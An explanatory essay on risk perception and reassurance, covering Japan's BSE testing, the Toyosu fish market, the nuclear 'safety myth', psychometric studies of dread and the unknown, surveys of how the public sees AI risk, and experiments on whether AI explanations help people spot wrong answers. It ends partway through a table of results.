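In October 2001 the health and agriculture ministers told the public that the tests would catch every infected animal before it reached the market, and invited people to eat beef with peace of mind. The Science Council believed that the panic slowly faded as people accepted this, and that a misunderstanding had therefore given them peace of mind. The Council cited no survey, and the panic might have faded anyway as months passed without anyone in Japan falling ill.

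There is better evidence that shoppers valued the tests. McCluskey and colleagues (2005) surveyed customers of a Japanese food cooperative and estimated that they would pay over 50% more for beef tested for BSE. But shoppers who think a test catches every infected animal are paying for safety as well as reassurance, so the figure does not measure the value of reassurance alone.

The beef was very safe, so people were right to feel secure. But they credited the wrong measure for that safety, which made the measure hard to withdraw. After the United States found BSE in December 2003, Japan demanded that American exporters test all their cattle too. Six months later, its own negotiators had to admit that the tests could not detect the disease in young animals.

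Testing cattle under 21 months became voluntary in August 2005, but every prefecture continued it. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *牛海綿状脳症（BSE）対策* shows that the national government subsidised these tests for up to three more years. Iwate Prefecture's *BSEスクリーニング検査対象月齢の見直しについて* (2013) records that the subsidy ended in July 2008 and that every local government kept testing. FarmingUK's *Japan-BSE Testing*, citing a Mainichi newspaper survey, put the lost subsidy at about 200 million yen a year. If the cost stayed the same, local governments spent about a billion yen of their own money over the next five years on tests that the commission considered unnecessary.

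The Science Council called testing beyond the scientific standard "a cost of peace of mind". It also suspected local governments of using the tests to make their beef stand out, which it thought advertised a danger that did not exist. A less cynical explanation is that no prefecture could easily stop testing alone, because its beef would have been the only untested beef in the shops.

The Japan Times' *BSE tests on 48-month cattle to end* (2013) reported that farmers were sticking with blanket testing that April, as the health ministry prepared to raise the age limit again. Blanket testing ended on 1 July 2013, when the national age limit for testing rose to 48 months. Kumamoto Prefecture's *BSE（牛海綿状脳症）全頭検査の見直しについて* (2013) gives three reasons for stopping: the Food Safety Commission had found that the new limit would have a negligible effect on health, consumers and the trade seemed to understand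 the change, and the ministries had asked all prefectures to stop at the same time. Kumamoto expected to test about 15% as many cattle as before.

Aichi Prefecture's *牛の BSE 全頭検査の見直しについて* told residents that the feed rules and the removal of dangerous parts keep beef safe, and that the tests only check whether the feed rules are working. Nearly twelve years earlier, ministers had presented the tests as what kept beef safe. Japan now tests cattle at slaughter only if they behave abnormally or have neurological symptoms, according to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries' *BSEの対策概要*. The ministry's 2025 budget still included 234 million yen towards testing cattle that die on farms, partly to secure the trust of consumers and producers.

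### The Toyosu market

In 2016 Tokyo was about to move its wholesale fish market from Tsukiji, where it had operated since 1935, to Toyosu. A gasworks at the Toyosu site had left benzene, cyanide and arsenic in the ground, and the city had spent about 86 billion yen cleaning it up. Yuriko Koike, who became governor that August, postponed the opening planned for 7 November, partly because the last round of groundwater monitoring was not finished. In September the city admitted that the layer of clean soil it had described to the public was missing under the main buildings, which stood over hollow basements instead.

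The monitoring results published in January 2017 were far worse than earlier ones. Benzene reached 79 times the environmental standard and arsenic 3.8 times, and cyanide, which should have been undetectable, was found at dozens of points. A retest in March found benzene at 100 times the standard, or about 1 milligram per litre.

Japan sets the standard low enough that a person could safely drink two litres of the water a day for a lifetime, but nobody was going to drink the groundwater at Toyosu or wash fish in it. In the ISO/IEC guide's terms, there was a hazard but hardly any exposure. The city's expert panel concluded in March 2017 that the market was safe above ground, because concrete and asphalt separated it from the soil. Koike accepted that the site met the legal requirements, but said that the public still did not have peace of mind about it.

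Public unease was only part of the reason for the delay. Mercury vapour in the basement air had reached seven times the national guideline value, and the panel wanted the city to deal with the air and water below ground. Tokyo had also promised more than safety. In 2010 its assembly resolved that the market should not open until the contamination was gone, which the city took to mean that the groundwater would meet the environmental standard. People who pointed to the benzene readings in 2017 were asking the city to keep that promise, even if benzene at those levels posed almost no danger to anyone buying fish.

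The city spent about 3.8 billion yen on ventilation, stronger pumps and concrete for the basement floors. It also dropped the groundwater target. The market opened on 11 October 2018, 23 months late. Traders had already paid for refrigeration and other equipment at Toyosu, and the city set aside about 5 billion yen to compensate them.

The works reduced a small risk from vapour, but the delay kept traders at Tsukiji, an ageing, partly open-air market, for almost two more years. Tests in 2017 found arsenic, lead and other pollutants above the standard in Tsukiji's soil too. Koike argued that Tsukiji was safe because concrete and asphalt covered the ground, which was also the panel's reason for calling Toyosu safe.

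It is hard to tell whether the delay reassured anyone, because pollsters mostly asked whether the market should move, not whether people would feel comfortable eating fish sold there. The delay may have alarmed shoppers who would otherwise never have heard of the readings. It hardly made the fish any safer, but it did make the city more open about the site, so people had better reason to trust what the city told them.

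### The nuclear "safety myth"

The risks from beef and from Toyosu's groundwater were small. The risk from nuclear power was much larger, and the effort to reassure people may have increased it.

Before 2011 Japan had 54 commercial reactors, which supplied about 30% of its electricity. Maciejewska (2020), in *Security in Contemporary Japan*, describes how politicians, utilities and their allies won support for them in a country that remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They presented nuclear power as cheap, clean and, above all, absolutely safe. Critics call this last claim the "safety myth" (*anzen shinwa*). It survived the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, after which Japanese scientists argued that Japan had better expertise and technology.

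Tomio Kinoshita, a former president of Koshien University who lectures on risk, says that government bodies and companies often insisted an accident could never happen, while opponents demanded zero risk. Both positions made it hard to say that an accident was unlikely and to explain what to do if one occurred.

Critics think that the promise of complete safety made the plants more dangerous, in four steps:

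1. To win the consent of nearby towns, the government and the utility promise that a serious accident cannot happen.
2. Any later upgrade or evacuation drill then looks like an admission that one can. Residents may ask why the plant ever ran without the upgrade, and opponents may cite it in court.
3. The utility and the regulator postpone the measure or avoid it.
4. The plant remains more dangerous than it need be and its neighbours less prepared, while they feel safer than they are.

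On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the utility TEPCO. Cooling failed and three reactors melted down. The official investigations support much of the argument. The National Diet's independent commission reported in 2012 that regulators were reluctant to make new rules because they were so committed to the idea that the plants were safe. Later that year TEPCO admitted it had worried that adding protection against severe accidents might make local people anxious and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. In a 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency named the widespread assumption that such an accident was unthinkable as a major factor.

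The evidence is clearest for evacuation planning. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, wanted to bring Japan's emergency zones into line with international guidance, but the nuclear regulator objected that this would worry the public. In 2010 Niigata Prefecture, where an earthquake had damaged a nuclear plant in 2007, planned a drill for a combined earthquake and nuclear accident. The regulator advised that this could make residents anxious, so the prefecture rehearsed for heavy snow instead. When the government ordered the first evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi, only about a fifth of residents in the host town knew there had been an accident, according to the Diet commission.

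The argument explains the plant's weak physical defences less well. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers responded by asking an engineering society to study the method, and did not build defences. Fear of alarming the public may have influenced them, but so may the cost and their doubts about the calculation. The Diet commission found that TEPCO opposed new rules because they would interfere with operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. It also found that the regulators were too close to the industry. A utility could have had most of these motives without promising complete safety.

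Some plants made safety improvements under the same political conditions. From the 1990s, utilities voluntarily added equipment for severe accidents, such as vents to relieve pressure, but they prepared for faults inside the plant and neglected earthquakes and tsunamis. At the Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps before 2011, and two of its three emergency generators kept working through the tsunami. Official language had changed too. The government's white paper on nuclear safety for 2000 called for a move from "absolute safety" to assessing risk, as the Science Council noted in 2005.

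TEPCO's admission also needs some caution, because the company made it after the accident, under pressure to explain itself, and its claim that it held back for fear of worrying people shifts part of the blame to the public. The investigations make a strong case that the safety myth delayed evacuation planning and rules on severe accidents, but they do not show that TEPCO would have built a higher seawall without the myth.

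#### Distrust with good reason

The public had good reason to suspect TEPCO of hiding the truth about nuclear safety, although promoters of nuclear power often treated public distrust as a failure to understand the technology. TEPCO had falsified inspection records and hidden cracks in its reactors. Shortly after this was disclosed, the Institute of Nuclear Safety System, a research body founded by the utility Kansai Electric, carried out a poll in 2002. The Science Council reported that 32% of respondents strongly agreed and 41% somewhat agreed that the government and the power companies were not disclosing the truth about nuclear safety.

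Kinoshita likewise thinks people distrusted government bodies and companies mainly because these organizations withheld information, on the principle that it was best not to "wake a sleeping child". Teaching people more about reactors would not have addressed this complaint. In the formula that multiplies safety by trust, a utility that hides defects deserves a lower score for both.

Fear of accidents did not rise with distrust, however. The institute also asked people how anxious they were about accidents at nuclear facilities. In late 1999, two months after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura that killed two workers, 65% were very or fairly anxious. In 2002, after the TEPCO scandal, the figure was 50%, lower than in any of the institute's six earlier surveys. People may have seen the falsified records as evidence about the company's honesty more than about the chance of an accident,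 although hidden cracks are evidence about both.

Many people were anxious about nuclear power but still accepted it. In the 1999 survey, 7% thought it good to use nuclear power and another 63% thought its use unavoidable. Since 65% were anxious, at least 35% of respondents must have been anxious and accepted it. High acceptance was therefore weak evidence that people felt secure.

The Science Council's 2005 chapter on nuclear power put improving safety first among its recommendations and called on plant operators and regulators to earn people's trust. But another aim was to ease worry that exceeded the actual danger. The chapter's table of hazards included the heat a reactor keeps producing after it shuts down, and the safeguards it listed, continued cooling and an emergency cooling system, failed at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

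## Perceived risk and what drives it

Polls can show that people are anxious about a technology without showing why. Since the 1970s, psychologists have looked for the reasons by studying perceived risk, meaning how risky people judge something to be. In an approach called the psychometric paradigm, they ask people to rate many hazards, then look for features that the most feared ones share. The best-known finding is that perceived risk varies with how much dread a hazard inspires and how unknown it seems, neither of which measures how many people it harms.

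### Rating thirty hazards

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to infer how much risk people accept. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues decided to ask them instead. In a study published in 1978, they gave a list of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, to 76 people from the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 American adults, keeping the questions as close to the originals as they could. It had four steps:

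1. Some participants judged each item's benefits to society and the others judged the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 20 was twice as risky as an item scored 10.
2. Everyone decided whether each item's present risk was acceptable, and if not, by what factor it should change.
3. Everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales.
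4. The researchers averaged the ratings and used a statistical method called factor analysis to reduce the nine scales to a few dimensions.

The table gives the 2013 ratings for two of the items, with the results of the factor analysis in the last two columns.

| What a rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Loading on "unknown" | Loading on "dread" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
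| Delayed harm | 4.39 | 2.23 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | 3.73 | 5.70 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

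Factor analysis starts from the correlations between scales. Hazards that people dreaded, for example, also tended to be ones they considered fatal (a correlation of 0.75) and hard to control (0.70). When several scales rise and fall together, one number can stand in for all of them. With two such numbers for each hazard, the model is:

standardised rating ≈ (loading on unknown × unknown score) + (loading on dread × dread score)

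A loading measures, from −1 to 1, how closely a scale follows a dimension. The average of the nine squared loadings in a column is the share of the variation that the dimension accounts for, which is 47% for the unknown and 37% for dread. Scoring each hazard on these two dimensions instead of all nine scales therefore preserves 84% of the variation.

Researchers name the dimensions themselves after seeing which scales group together, and the groups were less tidy in 1978. Control and voluntariness grouped with the unknown dimension then, and the rating of dread loaded about equally on both dimensions (0.67 and 0.60). Fox-Glassman and Weber think dread now accounts for more of the variation than it did in 1978, perhaps because of round-the-clock news, but they warn that both samples were too small for a precise comparison.

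### Dread raises perceived risk, but the unknown may not

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed the first decade of this research, including a larger analysis of 81 hazards on 18 scales. Dread was the more important dimension. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it to be, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk.

In the 2013 data, perceived risk also rose with dread, by about 4.4 points for each additional point. But it fell by about 4.5 points for each additional point on the unknown dimension. Together, the two dimensions explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk across the 30 items. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64 and smoking and fire fighting at 56. Apart from nuclear power, these are familiar dangers. People thought that those exposed to food colouring understood it poorly,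 yet its perceived risk was only 17.

This comparison is between different hazards, so it does not show that making a technology more mysterious would calm people down. The best-known hazards on the list are well known partly because they kill people. Fatality also has a loading of −0.70 on the unknown dimension, so a hazard can score high on that dimension by being unlikely to kill. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales separately, newer hazards did seem riskier than older ones with otherwise similar ratings. That estimate is fragile because the analysis used nine closely related scales and only 30 items. In the same analysis, more controllable hazards also seemed riskier, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

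Decades of familiarity apparently did not make nuclear power seem safe. In 1978 it was extreme on both dimensions, dread and the unknown. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 items on the unknown dimension, but people still dreaded it and still ranked it second for risk.

The link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it also looks weaker than it did. In 1978 participants wanted larger reductions for the hazards they considered riskier, with correlations of 0.75 among those who had judged benefits and 0.66 among those who had judged risks. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. But some of the 2013 answers are very strange. Participants who had judged risks apparently wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but were content with smoking and almost content with handguns. Those who had judged benefits gave much the same pattern of answers, so random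 noise is an unlikely explanation. Some answers may have been attached to the wrong items. Until someone repeats the study, the 2013 result is weak evidence that the link has disappeared.

### Mistakes and values in lay judgements

In the Science Council's two formulas, experts multiply severity by probability and everyone else adds emotion to severity. *Rating the Risks*, a companion to the 1978 study, tested something close to this by comparing experts with three lay groups: League members, students and members of a local club. The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The lay groups' ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

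This supports the Science Council's account of experts, but the Council's formula for everyone else is too simple. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from four things: dread, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Laypeople did consider how many people a hazard kills, including how many it might kill in a bad year, which an annual average doesn't show.

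The difference was especially clear for nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about 1 in 2,000,000 in any year with 100 reactors operating. Multiplying deaths by probability gives an average of 0.0017 deaths a year from such an accident, a tiny number compared with deaths from road accidents. The death tolls are not strictly comparable, since the official figure left out later deaths from cancer and respondents may have included them.

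Someone who rates nuclear power as very risky may misjudge how large an accident would be, believe that killing thousands of people at once is especially bad, or both. That belief is a value judgement of the kind engineers build into a risk matrix, and a single risk rating doesn't separate it from the factual mistake.

Researchers disagree about how much weight laypeople's views of risk deserve. Slovic (1987) argued that laypeople lack some information but have a richer idea of risk than experts, one that includes legitimate concerns such as whether people chose the risk and whether those who bear it also benefit. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew nearly the opposite lesson from Slovic's research. He concluded that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk, and that sensible policy should follow the statistical evidence.

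The two positions conflict less if they apply to different parts of the judgement. Sunstein is right that a government should not plan for 100,000 deaths just because a quarter of respondents guessed that number. But no statistic can establish how much worse it is for 1,000 people to die together than separately. Researchers could separate mistaken estimates from values by giving people the best available estimate and asking them to rate the risk again. People who change their rating were relying on a wrong number, while the rest may be expressing a value or may distrust whoever supplied the estimate.

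### Liking something makes it seem safer

"Emotion" in the Science Council's formula covers reactions such as shock at the suffering of vCJD patients or anger when the victims are children. Psychologists have also found that people often judge a risk by their general feeling about its source, a shortcut that Slovic calls the affect heuristic in a 2010 article on the psychology of risk. People who like a technology tend to judge its benefits high and its risks low, while those who dislike it tend to do the reverse.

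In reality, risks and benefits probably tend to go together, if only because people rarely put up with something that is both dangerous and useless. Slovic and his colleagues tested whether feeling produces the opposite pattern in people's judgements. When participants learned that a technology's benefits were large, they tended to see it as less risky, although the information had nothing to do with risk. Time pressure, which gave people less chance to think, strengthened this inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

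These experiments matter more here than correlations do because they changed perceived risk while the technology stayed the same. Surveys are harder to interpret. In the 1978 study and its 2013 repeat, different people rated risk and benefit, and neither study found any clear relationship between the average ratings across the 30 items. The inverse relationship usually appears when the same person rates both, perhaps because the person's general feeling affects both answers, or because people who have just called something useless are reluctant to call it safe.

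### Why trust falls faster than it rises

The Science Council traced the public demand for absolute safety to unease and distrust. It thought people were uneasy more because they had a great deal of conflicting information than because they had too little. It argued that people in that situation pay most attention to warnings, because missing a true warning could be fatal, while missing a reassuring report does no harm.

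Trust appears to respond to news in a similarly lopsided way. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, and called this the asymmetry principle. He and his colleagues had asked 103 students how imagined news events at a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, and the bad events had a much larger effect than the good ones. He attributed conflicts over risk to participatory democracy and to technological and social changes that destroy trust, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality.

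Later surveys suggest that the asymmetry is real but depends on what people already think. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004), a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. But people with firm opinions for or against the food mostly interpreted events to fit those opinions, and the asymmetry was clearest among people in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), based on two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, found that both people's initial trust and whether the news was good or bad mattered. In studies like Slovic's, people also had to predict their reactions, and they may react differently to real news.

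This kind of asymmetry need not be a bias. Suppose a resident thinks there is an 80% chance that a plant's operator is honest. Suppose also that honest operators have a cover-up exposed in 1% of years, and dishonest ones in 20%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a year without an exposed cover-up should raise the resident's estimate only to about 83%, because most dishonest operators also avoid exposure in a given year. An exposed cover-up should lower it to about 17%, and the operator would then need around 14 years without another to get back to 80%.

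The resident in this example has reasoned correctly, because bad news about an operator's honesty is more informative than the absence of bad news. The operator could speed up the recovery of trust only by offering evidence that a dishonest operator could not easily produce, such as access for outside inspectors. Losing trust does not necessarily make people more afraid of an accident, as Japanese polls after the TEPCO scandal illustrate.

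### Do the two dimensions hold up?

If dread and the unknown are basic features of how people think about risk, the same scales should group together for every hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined this with survey data on how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together for all four hazards, and being unknown to the public and to scientists always belonged to another group. But for two of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group.

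The same two scales had already moved from the unknown dimension to dread between 1978 and 2013. Control may be a separate concern from both. A person can dread a disease but feel in control because they can stay at home. They can also feel little dread of a vaccine and still object to an employer requiring it. A researcher who reports only dread and the unknown would miss that objection.

Another limit of the classic scales is that researchers choose them in advance. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) instead used language to predict the perceived risk of the 1,004 sources of risk in the Basel Risk Norms, which include vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for related words. The researchers combined embeddings based on ordinary text with others based on free association,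 the words people think of when they hear a term. The combination predicted perceived risk about as well as the psychometric scales did, and it captured dimensions related to feeling and frequency that the scales miss.

Good prediction does not show what causes people to judge something risky. If people associate "nuclear" with "bomb", the association could cause their fear, the fear could cause the association, or news coverage could cause both. But the result suggests that nine questions written in the 1970s leave out part of what people respond to.

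### How risky people think AI is

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the psychometric method to AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 1,100 people in Germany, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education, about 71 things AI might do or cause within ten years. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios, so each scenario received roughly 230 sets of ratings. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 as neutral.

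Average perceived risk was 34.7, and only a few scenarios fell below neutral. Misuse of AI by criminals scored highest, at 68.4, followed by AI supervising people's private lives, at 67.1, and AI determining warfare, at 66.4. People thought a humorous AI posed the least risk, at −22.5. Average perceived benefit was slightly negative, at −5.2. People rated medical diagnosis the most useful application, at 32.3.

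The scenarios people considered riskier also tended to seem less useful to them (correlation −0.52). The affect heuristic would produce this correlation, but it would also appear if the dangerous scenarios, such as AI deciding about people's deaths, really were less useful. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in how positive or negative people felt about the scenarios, with benefit weighted somewhat more heavily (0.67, against −0.49 for risk). The fit is so close partly because "useful or useless" and "positive or negative" are similar questions, and their answers correlated at 0.90.

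How likely people thought a scenario was had no significant relationship with its perceived risk. This does not show that the public ignores probability, as the Science Council's formula assumes, because participants judged whether the development would happen, not how likely it was to hurt someone if it did. For example, a person can be certain that AI will write jokes and still expect no harm from them.

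#### AI researchers and the public

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same team, compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany.

| Average rating (−100 to 100) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

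The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, but still felt slightly negative about the scenarios overall. They also gave risk less weight. A change in perceived benefit affected a person's overall view about twice as much as an equal change in perceived risk among the public, and about three times as much among the experts. The experts' ratio is imprecise because there were so few of them, and the reported standard error is compatible with anything from about two to seven. If the ratio is roughly right, agreeing about the risks would not fully reconcile the two groups, because they would still disagree about how much the risks matter.

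The experts' ratings don't measure the actual risk, so the public's extra 15 points don't show that the public is too worried. *Rating the Risks* could check both groups against estimates of annual deaths, but nobody has such figures for the AI survey's 71 scenarios, many of which had not happened. The survey's experts were recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and published email addresses, and 11 of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic. Experts may know more about what the systems can do, but people who build a technology for a living also have reasons to like it, and liking it lowers perceived risk.

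#### What worries people in Japan

Tanibe (2026), in *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, points out that someone who reports little risk may mean that an event won't happen, or that it will happen and doesn't matter. Most risk questions don't separate these two judgements, but Tanibe's Japanese survey did. In December 2024 it polled 1,000 people aged 20 to 69 from an online panel. More of them saw mainly advantages in AI (46.0%) than mainly disadvantages (16.2%).

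Their most common worry was about unforeseen risks rather than a specific harm such as unemployment. Asked about six possible consequences of AI's spread, 65.8% agreed that it would create risks nobody had anticipated. Tanibe connects this with the unknown dimension. People who felt that AI was close to their own lives worried somewhat less about unforeseen risks (standardised coefficient −0.11). This means that a person one standard deviation higher in closeness was about a tenth of a standard deviation less worried. But people who scored higher on a science quiz worried more, by a similar amount (0.12), even though knowing about science, like feeling familiar with a technology, might seem to make it less unknown.

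Tanibe then asked participants to rate nine events involving the data used to train AI, both on how likely each was and on how bad it would be for society. On five-point scales, participants rated developers training AI on what users type into it as the most likely event (3.86) but also the least bad (3.20). They rated hackers stealing training data as the worst (3.97). A single question about "risk" would not have separated likelihood from severity.

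People who felt close to AI considered all nine events less bad, with coefficients between −0.08 and −0.15. They also thought leaks were slightly less likely, but not the use of people's data for training. Tanibe warns that familiarity with AI does not reduce problems with data, so this tolerance may lead people to overlook risks or trust developers too much. People who believed AI makes ethical decisions also thought leaks were less bad, which makes little sense if the cause is a hacker or a careless employee. Tanibe suspects that a generally favourable image of AI influenced how they judged particular risks, consistent with the affect heuristic.

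The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people worry less about their data or whether people who worry less use AI more. Its online panel also leaves out people who avoid the internet, and 354 participants had used generative AI, a higher share than in a government survey for the same year. Many more people use generative AI now, so average attitudes may well have changed.

The German and Japanese surveys did not measure harm, so their results do not show whether people who feel close to AI suffer fewer data leaks or whether the scenarios with the highest perceived risk will injure anyone. They also do not show whether people's feelings of safety or unease are justified.

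### Changing the impression without changing the risk

Perceived risk depends on the severity and probability of harm, but also on dread, liking, a sense of control and perhaps familiarity. Anyone who changes these feelings can make a system seem safer without reducing the severity or probability of harm. The feelings can also change in response to real improvements, so a change in them doesn't show whether the system has become safer.

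| What people respond to | A change that can also reduce harm | A change in the impression alone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A stop button that halts the system | A stop button connected to nothing |
| Familiarity | Practice at recognising the system's typical errors | Months of use in which errors go unnoticed |
| Catastrophic potential | Strict limits on what the system can operate | Advertising that mentions only harmless uses |
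| Liking | A clearer design that prevents misunderstandings | A friendlier name and voice |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Experiments on the affect heuristic show that information about benefits alone can lower perceived risk, and a more likeable presentation might do the same. The evidence for familiarity is mainly correlational, and nuclear power still frightened people after they had lived with it for decades. A false sense of control can increase the actual risk, because a user who trusts a useless stop button may take chances they would otherwise avoid.

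People can also feel less safe when the risk has fallen, as they might after an evacuation drill. Similarly, a developer that publishes its system's failures may frighten users while helping them avoid those failures.

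## Explanations and a reassuring manner in AI systems

Developers can make an AI system's answers more convincing by adding an explanation, a list of sources or a statement of how sure the system is. They can also train the system to sound warmer. Researchers have tested whether these additions help people notice wrong answers, and whether warmer systems give more wrong answers.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

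Appropriate reliance means following an AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong. People over-rely if they accept a wrong answer and under-rely if they reject a right one. These terms apply both to a student using a chatbot and to a driver using a driver-assistance system.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
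| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 (87.5%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 37.5 points | 5 points |
| All answers accepted | 80 | 94 |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 80 | 78 |

With explanations, users accept 14 more answers, but the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers falls from 37.5 points to 5. The gap would be 100 points if users accepted every correct answer and no incorrect ones, and zero if they accepted everything. The explanations have made users much worse at judging which answers to accept, although a developer might report the higher acceptance as an improvement.

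The number of correct decisions hardly changes, because users accept six more right answers but also eight more wrong ones. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the AI were right more than about 84% of the time, explanations would increase the number of correct decisions. At 95% accuracy, users would make about 91 correct decisions out of 100 with explanations and 86 without them, but a user who accepted every answer would make 95. Users can therefore score well on a simple count of correct decisions by blindly accepting a good system's answers. The count also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although accepting a wrong drug dose may do far more harm than needlessly double-checking a right one.

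Acceptance rates also don't separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. Researchers therefore often ask participants for their own answer, show them the AI's, and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this procedure. It allows two more precise measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
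- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose the users in the example start with the wrong answer in 30 of the 80 cases the AI gets right, and with the right answer in 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. On their own, they would get 62 questions right. When the AI gives no explanations, they switch to its answer in 20 of the 30 cases (67%) and keep their own in 10 of the 12 (83%), so they get 80 right, the same as the AI alone. When the AI explains its answers, they switch in 26 of the 30 (87%) but keep their own in only 2 of the 12 (17%), so they get 78 right.

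A trust questionnaire can't replace these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, whether or not they can recognise its mistakes.

### Early experiments on explanations

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype food recommender that provided a real explanation, an explanation with no content, or no explanation. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. A year later, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people with legal expertise misleading explanations of an algorithm for bail decisions. The algorithm used race and gender, but the explanations left these out, which led people to trust the algorithm more.

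Both experiments measured trust, so they could not show whether people made worse decisions. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021, using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People did better with the AI's advice than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

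Language models can write a fluent explanation of any length for almost any answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in the answer. Participants read a question with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the experiments on length, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones, or only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34.

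Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. A randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the single sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' analysis favoured no real difference between the two explanation lengths.

The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on this measure, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations mostly failed to convey it. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so high confidence is more justified on average, but that doesn't help a reader find the mistakes that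 remain.

### Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Two recent experiments measured how often people accept right and wrong answers from language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. They showed each person answers from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and varied whether the answers came with an explanation, sources or both. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

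In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before giving an answer, and another saw a summary of the trace.

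| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | | |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
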